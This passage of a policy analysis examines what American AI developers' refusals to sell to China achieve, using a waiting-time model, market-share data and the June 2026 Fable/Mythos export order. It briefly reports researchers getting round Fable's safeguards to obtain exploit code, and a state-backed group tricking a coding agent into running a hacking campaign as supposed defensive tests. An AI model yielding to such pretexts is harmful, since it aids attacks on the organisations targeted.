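*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) provides a simple model that can be adapted to estimate this effect. The paper is about whether a laboratory should release a powerful AI model as open weights, keep it under control, or give selected defenders early access. Commey argues that keeping it closed delays only those who lack another route to a comparable AI model, so it may hold back small defenders more than a foreign intelligence agency. The version below adapts Commey's model to a company that refuses Chinese customers. The actor waiting for a substitute is a Chinese AI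 developer, and the substitute is its own AI model equivalent to the best American one.

The model starts from the time when the actor first obtains an adequate substitute, which Commey treats as random because nobody knows it in advance. He lists several routes to a substitute, including independent development, theft, distillation, access through intermediaries, and releases by other companies. Each route has a constant rate, which measures how likely it is to succeed in the next short stretch of time if it hasn't yet. If the only available route has a rate of 0.4 a year, the average wait is 1/0.4, or two and a half years, and the chance of success within the first year is about 33%.

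The developer needs only one route to work, so its wait ends when the first one succeeds. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Each route has a tiny chance of success on any given day, and two successes on the same day are unlikely enough to ignore, so the chance that some route succeeds that day is the sum of the separate chances. With rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the expected wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

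Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer's own research has a rate of 0.4 a year and suitable open releases by others have a rate of 0.2. The developer can also copy from three American companies through distillation, at a rate of 0.2 for each, so the total is 1.2 a year.

| Routes available | Total rate per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 1.2 | 10 months |
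| One American company shuts its route | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Two shut theirs | 0.8 | 15 months |
| All three shut theirs | 0.6 | 20 months |
| One shuts its route and copiers shift fully to the other two | 1.2 | 10 months |

The first company to refuse adds two months, the second adds three and the third adds five. Each route matters more when fewer others remain, so a lone refusal adds the least time, and its value rises if other companies follow. The last row shows the extreme case of the replaceability argument, in which copiers send the other two companies all the requests they would have sent to the first. Each remaining route then speeds up to 0.3, and the refusal achieves nothing. How far copiers can do this depends on how well the other two companies detect them.

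Averages can make a small delay look more decisive than it is. The developer's chance of having an equivalent model within a year is 70% when all routes are open, 63% when one company refuses and still 45% when all three do.

The benefit of the delay depends on how others use it. Commey considers defenders who receive a model early and need time to put protection in place, much like the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. If they finish at a rate μ and the adversary finds a substitute at a rate λ, the defenders finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ), provided that nobody publishes the model in the meantime. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 a year, or about five months of work on average. With the rates above, the defenders' chance of finishing first is 68% when all the adversary's routes are open, 71% when one company refuses and 81% when all three refuse.

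### How sensitive the delay is to its assumptions

Nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists the time that sophisticated actors need to find a substitute, by any route, among the quantities still missing. The closest evidence he cites comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. He warns that this lag is not the same as an actor's waiting time, since a developer may lack the computers or staff to use an open model.

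Still, the lag shows how much the answer could change. If open releases alone produced a substitute after five and a half months on average, their rate would be about 2.2 a year instead of the 0.2 assumed in the example. With the other rates unchanged, the developer would wait 3.8 months when all routes were open and 4.0 months after one company refused. A single refusal would delay the developer by about a week, and all three together would delay it by less than a month. If the developer already has an adequate model, refusals cause no delay.

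Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. An open model may be good enough for customer service but too weak to find serious software flaws. If the open releases in the original example aren't good enough for the task, their rate no longer counts, and the developer waits 12 months even when everyone sells. One refusal then raises the wait to 15 months, a delay of three months instead of two.

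Copying one American model may also be a poor substitute for copying another. The example gave each company a rate of 0.2, but suppose the best model's rate is 0.4 and the other two are 0.1 each. The total is unchanged, but a refusal by the company with the best model would lengthen the wait from 10 months to 15, while a refusal by either of the others would add less than a month. In that case, a company has the most influence while its model is clearly ahead, and loses much of it when a rival catches up.

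Adding the rates also assumes that the routes are independent, which Commey acknowledges rules out common shocks. Suppose nobody yet knows how well distillation works, and it is equally likely to yield 0.4 a year from each company or nothing from any of them. The average rate per company is still 0.2, but one company's refusal now adds only about one month, because the other two companies are enough if distillation works, and refusing has no effect if it doesn't.

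One route may also speed up another. Chinese developers can use copied answers to improve their own research, and some then publish models that other Chinese developers build on. If all three American companies prevented copying, the rates of the other two routes might therefore fall as well, say from 0.4 to 0.3 a year for own research and from 0.2 to 0.1 for open releases. The wait would then be 30 months, compared with 20 if those rates stayed the same. This dependence makes a joint refusal more effective than the basic model implies. A developer may also need two things at once, such as copied data and enough chips, and then it must wait for the slower one. Changing the supply of the faster one has little effect.

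The refused developer can also try harder to find a substitute, so Commey lets each actor choose how much effort to put in. Effort raises the rate at which substitutes arrive, but its cost rises with the square of the effort. Extra effort is worth less when other routes are fast, because the substitute would have arrived soon anyway. So when a refusal closes one of those routes, the developer works harder on the rest.

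In this model, the developer's extra effort can undo a large part of the delay, but not all of it. If it brought the total rate back to 1.2, the developer would have the same incentive as before the refusal, and so no reason to make the extra effort. The following estimates assume that only the developer's own research responds to effort. They use Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35 a year, which sets how much the developer prefers an early substitute to a late one. When one American company refuses, the rate of own research rises from 0.4 to about 0.47, and the wait is 11 months instead of the 12 it would be without the extra effort. When all three refuse, the rate rises to about 0.66, and the wait is 14 months instead of 20.

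Even this may overstate what a refusal achieves, because the calculation covers only one model and leaves out what the developer learns. A developer that hires researchers and buys computers after a refusal still has them when it starts on the next model. If its own research stays at 0.66 a year and the three American companies later let it copy again, its total rate would be about 1.46 a year and its expected wait about eight months, two months shorter than if nobody had ever refused.

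## What happens inside China when an American developer refuses to sell?

OpenAI's block on customers in China took effect on 9 July 2024, but by 25 June both Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had published plans to take over those customers, according to Caixin Global. The customers could move to a Chinese model, buy the same OpenAI models from Microsoft, or keep using OpenAI unofficially. There is no public count of how many customers chose each option, so the best evidence is what the sellers offered and what developers said at the time.

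### The rush for OpenAI's customers

The Chinese offers were generous. Baidu promised 50 million free tokens for its Ernie model, plus extra tokens to match a customer's OpenAI credit. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens for Qwen-plus. Zhipu offered 50 million tokens for GLM-4, its GPT-4 competitor, and 100 million for a cheaper version. These figures come from *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* in the AI newsletter The Batch. Zhipu also offered training and consulting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local Chinese firms rush to fill the AI void* (2024).

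A customer-service program that handles 10,000 conversations a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would use up fifty million tokens in two and a half days. The free tokens therefore covered the cost of testing and switching to a new model. After that, the customer would have to pay, but would have some reason to stay because it had already rewritten its software for the new model.

Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible customers in Hong Kong and the mainland. Its Hong Kong office said "OpenAI makes its own decisions", according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. Microsoft owed OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, Liu notes in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. So when a customer moved from OpenAI to Microsoft, OpenAI still received a fifth of the revenue, and Microsoft, also an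 American company, kept the rest.

That route narrowed in October 2024, when Microsoft closed the service to individual developers on the mainland. One developer told Liu that Microsoft's salespeople had assured customers in June that there would be no regulatory obstacles. Others expected the closure to push individuals and small firms towards Chinese models. The customers therefore probably split by size, with large companies able to keep using OpenAI's models legally and small developers having to choose between a Chinese model and an unofficial route to an American one.

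### What did the block add?

Chinese developers were growing quickly before OpenAI left. By March 2024, more than 200 Chinese firms had tried to launch a large language model, and at least 117 had received government approval, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba's Qwen2 was already first in Hugging Face's ranking of open models, averaging 43 out of 100 against 37 for Meta's Llama 3. The ranking left out closed models, so Qwen2 may still have been well behind OpenAI's best. The chairman of iFlytek, a speech-technology company that also makes language models, conceded a gap at the time. iFlytek compared its newest model, launched at the end of June, with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released more than seven months earlier.

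The most direct evidence that Chinese developers gained customers also comes from iFlytek. A senior executive said that use of its API surged after the block, but gave no figure and was speaking to investors, which was a reason to emphasize growth. The company had released that new model less than two weeks before the block, so API use would probably have risen anyway.

For *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), the state newspaper Global Times interviewed developers and users, who generally expected the block to have little effect because OpenAI had never officially served China. Some also thought it would spur Chinese developers to work harder. These claims are in some tension, because if few customers lost access, few can have moved to Chinese rivals, and extra sales can't have given those rivals much motivation. The block might still have motivated them by convincing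 Chinese companies that they could lose American models at any time.

Bernard Leong, head of Dorje AI, expected the fight for OpenAI's customers to end in a "bloodbath" that would leave very few Chinese developers. This doesn't seem to have happened, since new developers such as Meituan were still entering two years later. The block probably led some small developers to switch to Chinese models sooner. It seems unlikely to have changed much for the largest companies, which could buy from Microsoft and were training their own models.

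### Leaks in Anthropic's rule

In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, the Financial Times reported that staff at several Chinese companies were still using Claude through subsidiaries and cloud providers. Ant Group had given employees corporate accounts through its Singapore business. ByteDance did not arrange access, but five employees said the company had begun reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

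Neither practice broke American or Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). They broke only Anthropic's terms of service, so a company mainly risked losing its accounts. This is an important weakness of withholding compared with denial, because a government can fine or prosecute those who get round its orders, while a developer can do little more than close the account and look for the next one.

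ByteDance's reimbursements also suggest that other models don't fully replace Claude. The company had its own models and bought OpenAI's through Microsoft, yet its engineers still paid for Claude and it reimbursed them. Programming seems to be where Chinese users find American models hardest to replace. In *Claude Code's Future in China?* (ChinAI, 2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts that the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in and around Hangzhou and Shanghai in January 2026 and found none who used Chinese coding tools. Wang warned that confirmation bias might have affected this impression, and developers who talk to a visiting technology writer may not be typical.

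Anthropic responded by looking harder for such accounts and closing them. It had already gone further in the spring, when it put hidden code into Claude Code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese laboratory. After users discovered the code, an Anthropic engineer called it an experiment to prevent account abuse and copying, and said the company would remove it. The unofficial trade was still expanding rapidly in October 2026, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

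Despite these leaks, the rule probably prevents large, visible uses, because a company would be reckless to build a product for millions of people on an account that could be shut off without warning. But an engineer can still write code with a personal subscription, so the rule probably lets through much of the coding help that engineers want most. If so, it could have little effect on how many Chinese programmers use Claude even though it has a large effect on Anthropic's Chinese revenue.

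Anthropic's restrictions also affect companies that are careful about contracts, whatever their nationality. JPMorgan Chase removed Claude from the models available to its Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's terms, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports* (2026). Goldman Sachs had done the same in April. For a time, ByteDance engineers could claim Claude on expenses while Hong Kong bankers at the two American firms could not use it at work.

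### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government would restrict American models even if every American developer wanted to sell them. Any language model offered to the Chinese public needs approval from regulators, which gives the Communist Party control over what the models tell people. American developers would have to apply to the same authorities that reportedly told Chinese companies in 2023 not to offer ChatGPT. They would also face Chinese rules on sending data abroad, which Global Times cited as one possible reason for OpenAI's withdrawal.

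American developers can reach Chinese businesses more easily than Chinese consumers. Ford and Hawkins report that Microsoft has to work with local partners to sell products in China and, in keeping with local regulations, offers AI models only to established companies. So a large Chinese company can use an American model for its own work, but an American company cannot simply open a chatbot to the public. An American developer that refuses to serve China therefore gives up mainly business customers, because Beijing already keeps it out of most of the consumer market.

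On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security also put pressure on unofficial access by warning about relay services, which pass a developer's requests on to Chinese and foreign models. It said that some operators lacked proper qualifications and stored users' data without adequate encryption (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry acknowledged that other operators were legitimate and advised developers to choose authorised platforms. Its warning concerned data and did not ban foreign models.

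A month later the hidden code in Claude Code gave Chinese authorities and companies a better reason to object. Alibaba put the program on its list of high-risk software and barred employees from using Anthropic's tools from 10 July, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database warned users to remove the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, which allowed them to keep using Claude Code. Ding thinks officials recognised that developers might be unwilling to give it up.

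Alibaba's ban also suited its business, since it sells a competing tool called Qoder. A popular post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, predicted that all mainstream technology companies would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. Some weeks later, Ding found that not all of them had.

The same post contains a good argument that losing Claude could help Chinese developers. Its author wrote that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all had coding tools that their own programmers rarely used. If those programmers had no alternative, they would be worse off at first, but the tools would gain users and feedback and improve. This only works if the programmers switch, and the toolmakers don't get the feedback as long as programmers can still get Claude unofficially. Unofficial access therefore weakens both the refusal and the help it could give Chinese toolmakers.

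It is hard to tell how far the switch has gone. The market research firm IDC put Qoder's share of the Chinese market for AI coding tools at 47.6%. Ding hadn't found IDC's method but guessed that the firm surveyed companies, which would report the tool they had officially adopted and miss engineers who quietly used Claude Code.

### How much could an American company sell?

Microsoft provides the best evidence, because it has been trying to sell in China. ByteDance, its biggest Chinese AI customer, spends more than $1 billion a year, including on some ordinary cloud services. In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more, mostly on OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. Spending by Ant, Tencent and Meituan is not public. If each spent between a quarter and a half as much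 as ByteDance's $1 billion, and the extra $500 million were an annual sum, the four companies together would bring Microsoft about $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

Microsoft, after decades in China, earned 1.5% of its 2024 revenue there, or about $3.7 billion across all its products. An American developer could therefore probably earn a few billion dollars a year from Chinese customers. This is a rough guess, but it is of the same order as the $1 billion to $4 billion a year that Anthropic may be giving up by late 2026. Earning much more would require Beijing to open the consumer market, or Chinese companies to rely on American models for their main products, which Ant says it does not do.

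Beijing has less control over the part of this spending that supports the companies' business outside China. An American developer that refuses to sell to ByteDance therefore also withholds its models from products that ByteDance sells in other countries.

Even a willing seller can't count on keeping these customers. On 18 November, the day news of the ByteDance talks came out, the House Select Committee on China asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing. In the committee's *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, called the sale unacceptable for a company with crucial Pentagon contracts. Customers know this risk too, and a Chinese company that expects Washington to end the service will be slow to depend on it. This keeps sales below what the models' quality would justify.

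### Do American restrictions push Chinese developers towards open models?

Fear of losing access might make open models more attractive in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for this reaction in records from GitHub, a site where programmers share software projects, known as repositories. Programmers can copy someone else's project to use or change it, and the number of these copies, called forks, is a rough measure of interest in the project.

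The study covers the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the American export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each of these four events, Jin and colleagues compared the number of forks in the surrounding weeks with the number in the week just before the event. They did this separately for programmers in China and in the United States, and for language-model repositories and all others. The other repositories serve as a control, since a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub would affect them too.

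Around these events, weekly forks (copies) of language-model repositories rose by 14.3 per hundred repositories among Chinese programmers and by 1.2 among American ones. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

None of the four events was a company's refusal to sell. Chip controls give Chinese developers a particular reason to want open models, which they can adapt and shrink to run on the chips they have. A refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't affect chip supplies, and other American models stay on sale. So even if the export controls caused the whole increase, a single company's refusal would probably cause a smaller one.

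The controls may not have caused the whole increase. Jin and colleagues infer a programmer's country from the time of day, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American, which assigns 18 hours of every day to China and six to the United States. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours include the whole working day in London and the morning in New York. If the Chinese group therefore starts with many more forks, the same percentage rise in both groups would add many more forks to the Chinese count.

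The timing of the controls also makes their effect on forks harder to isolate. The week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday, so forks from China would have risen afterwards even without a new policy. The comparison with other repositories should remove some of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, and that release may have prompted a wave of forks unrelated to the controls. The study describes the link between the controls and the forks as an association.

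Some of the increase in forks of language-model repositories may have gone to American open models, which programmers in China also copied in large numbers. A fork therefore does not show that a programmer moved to a Chinese model.

The study also found that programmers in both countries copied new open models at about the same rate just after release, but growth levelled off earlier in the United States than in China. The absence of Claude and ChatGPT from the Chinese market could explain this, since Americans who tire of an open model can easily buy a better closed one. But Beijing's restrictions would have the same effect, and so would the lower cost of open models. A more direct test of whether a company's refusal to sell sends Chinese developers to open models would be to apply the same method to the weeks around 9 July 2024, when OpenAI's block began, or 5 September 2025, when Anthropic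 announced its ownership rule.

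## What happens in other countries when American models are sold or withheld?

American developers sell to nearly all third countries, so there are few refusals to study. The closest case to an experiment came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. The Chinese developer Z.ai grew quickly on one large marketplace while the models were unavailable. But Chinese models already accounted for about two thirds of that marketplace's traffic, and American firms, which could buy nearly any American model, used Chinese models almost as heavily as everyone else.

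### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strict safeguards and was on general sale, while only vetted partners could use Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

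The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, the order did not stop foreign attackers from doing this particular task, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes a wider government fear that hostile users would break through the safeguards that kept Mythos's hacking abilities out of reach. The government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

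This was denial, because the government ordered it, and foreign buyers probably reacted more strongly than they would have to a refusal by Anthropic alone. A customer whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, but one who sees Washington shut down a model has reason to worry about every American supplier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

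In another way the test was mild, because customers had used the lost model for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study of the episode, reports that the research firm Forrester judged Anthropic's direct loss to be limited because companies had hardly begun to build Fable into their work. The suspension also lacks a control group. Anthropic could not shut out only foreigners, so Americans lost the models at the same time and the two groups' behaviour cannot be compared.

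### Were the rival products a response?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists three alternatives that appeared within days of the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any company could download and run on its own hardware, and advertised its borderless access. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser consider all three announcements responses to the order rather than a coincidence.

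The advertising may well have been a response, but the Chinese and Brazilian models must have been under way already. Graylin and Rosenwasser date GLM-5.2 to the day after the order, while *Quantitative Analysis* dates its announcement to 16 June and the release of its weights to 17 June. Either way, Z.ai had less than a week, far too little time to train and test a model of this quality. Rio had an easier task because it started from Qwen, but a city government is unlikely to have planned, trained and published a model between a Friday evening and a Sunday.

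Sakana's case is less clear. Fugu is a small model that coordinates other models, so it protects a customer from export controls only if Washington cannot restrict those models.

The order gave all these sellers a better sales pitch, since they could now point to a real case of a model becoming unavailable overnight. Some Americans made the same pitch. Palantir, a US defence contractor, published a post urging customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

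### What customers did

The most detailed usage data come from the OpenRouter marketplace. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each developer's weekly share of the text that users sent to models there. Grouped by country, its figures look like this:

| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
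| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All others | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 points between the week of Fable's release and the end of June, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that most of this went to Z.ai. Measuring from the release week makes the loss look larger, though, because many people try a new model when it comes out. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic lost only 1.5 points. Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, roughly a fifth more than in the first, while the whole market grew by a third.

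The five Chinese developers in the table slipped as a group from 66.8% to 65.8%. Z.ai rose by 6.7 points, but the other four fell by a combined 7.7. The three American developers lost 3.6 points in total. Developers that the study doesn't list gained 4.6 points, and some of them may be Chinese, since Moonshot and Alibaba are missing from the list.

Even these changes are probably overstated. Z.ai is at zero in the weekly figures for early June, but in the same study's daily figures its older model, GLM-5.1, has about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the market. The weekly figures seem to leave out models with little traffic. If so, both Z.ai and the unlisted developers started higher than the table shows and gained less.

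The timing also casts doubt on the theory that the order drove customers to Z.ai. GLM-5.1 handled between 36 and 50 billion tokens on each of the three days after the order, less than usual. Two of those days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Its traffic jumped to about 231 billion tokens only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and within days most of the traffic had moved to the new model. Customers seem to have come for a new model that cost a tenth as much as Fable, and many would have come even without the order. Fable's absence may still have helped GLM-5.2 by removing a strong competitor while programmers were trying it out.

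Figures for the period after Fable's return are rougher. In August, Fortune (2026) put the American share of OpenRouter at about 30%, almost the same as in late June, and the Chinese share at more than 60%. So Fable's return did not visibly win back customers for American developers. But Fable came back on worse terms. Its new safety filter flagged more harmless programming requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, and after 7 July subscribers could use Fable only through separate usage credits. *Quantitative Analysis* found that by then, complaints on Hacker News and Reddit about Anthropic's own conduct had overtaken anger at the government. This makes it hard to separate customers who left because of the order from those who disliked the product that returned.

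### How far had Chinese models already spread?

American models were losing share on OpenRouter well before the order. Fortune reports that they carried roughly 70% of its traffic in the summer of 2025. By the first week of June 2026, before Anthropic released Fable, the three big American developers had 33%. The two figures may not be calculated in the same way, but the fall of about 37 points before the order is much larger than the 3 or 4 points during it.

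Good, cheap models can spread even if American companies don't withhold theirs. *Quantitative Analysis* cites data from RAND, a research organisation, showing that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025.

American buyers are the best test of why Chinese models succeed, because they rarely have to worry that an American developer will refuse them. In mid-July 2026 Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens that American firms processed on OpenRouter, according to Fortune. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) attributed American companies' growing use of Chinese open models to low prices and quality close to that of American models, and reported that the administration might ban the most advanced of these Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs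 of two House committees published a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models, The Record reported. The chairs called the trend a security risk. If American firms choose Chinese models nearly as often as everyone else does, fear of losing access to American models can't be the main reason Chinese models succeed.

OpenRouter's token counts also exaggerate that success because tokens measure the amount of text, regardless of its price. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that the marketplace's revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. Some models also use more text for the same work. In one comparison that *Quantitative Analysis* cites, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If a customer split its tasks evenly between them, GLM-5.2 would get 72%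 of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly programmers who want to compare models, so they are more willing to switch than a bank with a single supplier.

Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, but that total counts a student's experiment the same as a download that serves a million people. Governments' own projects are easier to interpret. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen, as does K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates. Both projects chose Qwen in 2025, so they were not reacting to the June order. The Emirates also host OpenAI's data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, which suggests that a government can build on a Chinese model and still buy American services.

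The closest examples of a joint refusal by American sellers are countries where American services are largely absent. Microsoft researchers estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had about 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, far above its share in most of the world. These countries also differ from others in many ways, including sanctions and their governments' attitudes to American technology. Still, the pattern is consistent with the earlier diversion arithmetic, in which Chinese developers gain far more when all American sellers leave a market than when only one does.

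### The argument for selling widely

Many critics of the June order think the United States will do better in AI if as much of the world as possible uses American models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* contrasts an arms race, in which secrecy and denial matter most, with a platform race, in which the outcome depends on whose products people adopt. It describes the United States as mainly pursuing the arms race and China as increasingly competing in the platform race.

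Graylin and Rosenwasser give an economic reason for this view. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so a country's success depends on how widely and safely its industries use it. In the case of exports, a foreign company that adopted an American model would write its software around it and train its staff to use it, and might also buy American cloud services. Other companies would choose the same tools because more people knew how to use them, and their habits would become technical standards. A seller who refused these customers would lose the later business and influence over standards as well as the first sale.

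This argument depends heavily on how hard it is to switch models. The harder it is, the more lasting influence early sales bring, and the more damage a refusal does, because customers lost to Qwen may never return. The June traffic suggests that switching is easy for programmers on OpenRouter, who moved from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 within about 48 hours. Firms that rely on one model for almost everything, as most firms in Demirer and colleagues' data did, are probably much slower. The diffusion argument is therefore strongest for large companies and governments, whose use is also what public token counts measure worst.

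Buyers who will find it hard to switch suppliers also need one they can trust. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that the June order damaged American companies' reputations in ways that will be difficult to repair. He expects customers to turn to China because he sees no European supplier that could take America's place. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also warns that countries may adopt Chinese AI products instead of American ones. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, noted how odd it was for the administration to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

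Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to American models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Its close allies in Europe responded by building their own system, Galileo, to avoid depending on an American promise. Russia and China also paid for their own systems, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars.

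The comparison is good, but it also suggests a limit to the damage. Galileo did not replace GPS, and most modern phones use both. A company that keeps a downloaded copy of Qwen in case it loses access to Claude may keep paying for Claude for years. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* on GLM-5.2, similarly predicted "partial routing, not overnight replacement". Few countries can build a Galileo for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. Most countries can therefore only choose whose models to use and how to protect themselves against losing them.

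It is unclear how much of this applies to a company's own refusals. The June order had no published criteria and, at first, no exception for allies, so foreign buyers could not have planned for it. Anthropic's ownership rule is public, and a German manufacturer with no Chinese shareholders can see that the rule doesn't affect it. There is less reassurance for a company that might take Chinese investment, or for the Hong Kong banks whose staff lost access to Claude because of Anthropic's terms. Withholding a model probably harms a seller's reputation less than a sudden government order does, if the seller's rules are clear and stay the same.

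### The argument for refusing some customers

Security is the main reason to accept these drawbacks. Tech Policy Press reports that officials suspected Chinese entities could use advanced American models to attack critical American infrastructure. One precedent is a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which its coding agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which broke into a small number of the targets. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group tricked the model into treating the attacks as defensive tests.

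An attacker could use a Chinese open model instead, but at least until recently it would have been less capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers had several models attempt a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven attempts in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.

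This is a strong argument for keeping the most dangerous capabilities from unvetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a weaker one for refusing customers by country. The hackers used Claude even though Anthropic did not offer it in China. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could notice the attack, whereas the maker of a downloaded model would have seen nothing. A refusal that moves ordinary users to open models may therefore reduce what the seller learns about misuse. Defenders abroad also need strong models, so a wide refusal can leave a friendly country's hospitals and banks with weaker protection against the same attackers.

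Selling widely also makes distillation easier, since each new market gives Chinese developers more subsidiaries and resellers through which to reach a model. If a few foreign buyers account for much of a developer's revenue, the developer can also come to depend on them, the reverse of what the diffusion argument assumes. A company that expects a billion dollars a year from ByteDance has a reason to hesitate before closing ByteDance's accounts over suspected copying. The same could happen with a Gulf government that both buys a developer's services and pays for the developer's data centres. Selling to thousands of smaller companies brings the benefits of diffusion with much less risk of this dependence.

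### Beijing's limits on its own exports

Buyers who turn to Chinese models also depend on a government for access. In the weeks around the June order, China's Ministry of Commerce met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the participants. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones, according to Quartz (2026). At that stage, officials had no timetable and could still have decided against any limits.

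The result was a set of draft export controls, which the government published on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies but leaves out access through APIs, websites and apps. It also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. So a foreign company can keep using DeepSeek's online service and keep any weights it has already downloaded. Beijing wants to supervise the transfer of controlled technology abroad, for instance when a company installs a restricted model on foreign servers.

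The strictest of China's draft export rules apply to a narrow group of technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that discover software flaws. Beijing's stated worry here is similar to Washington's in June.

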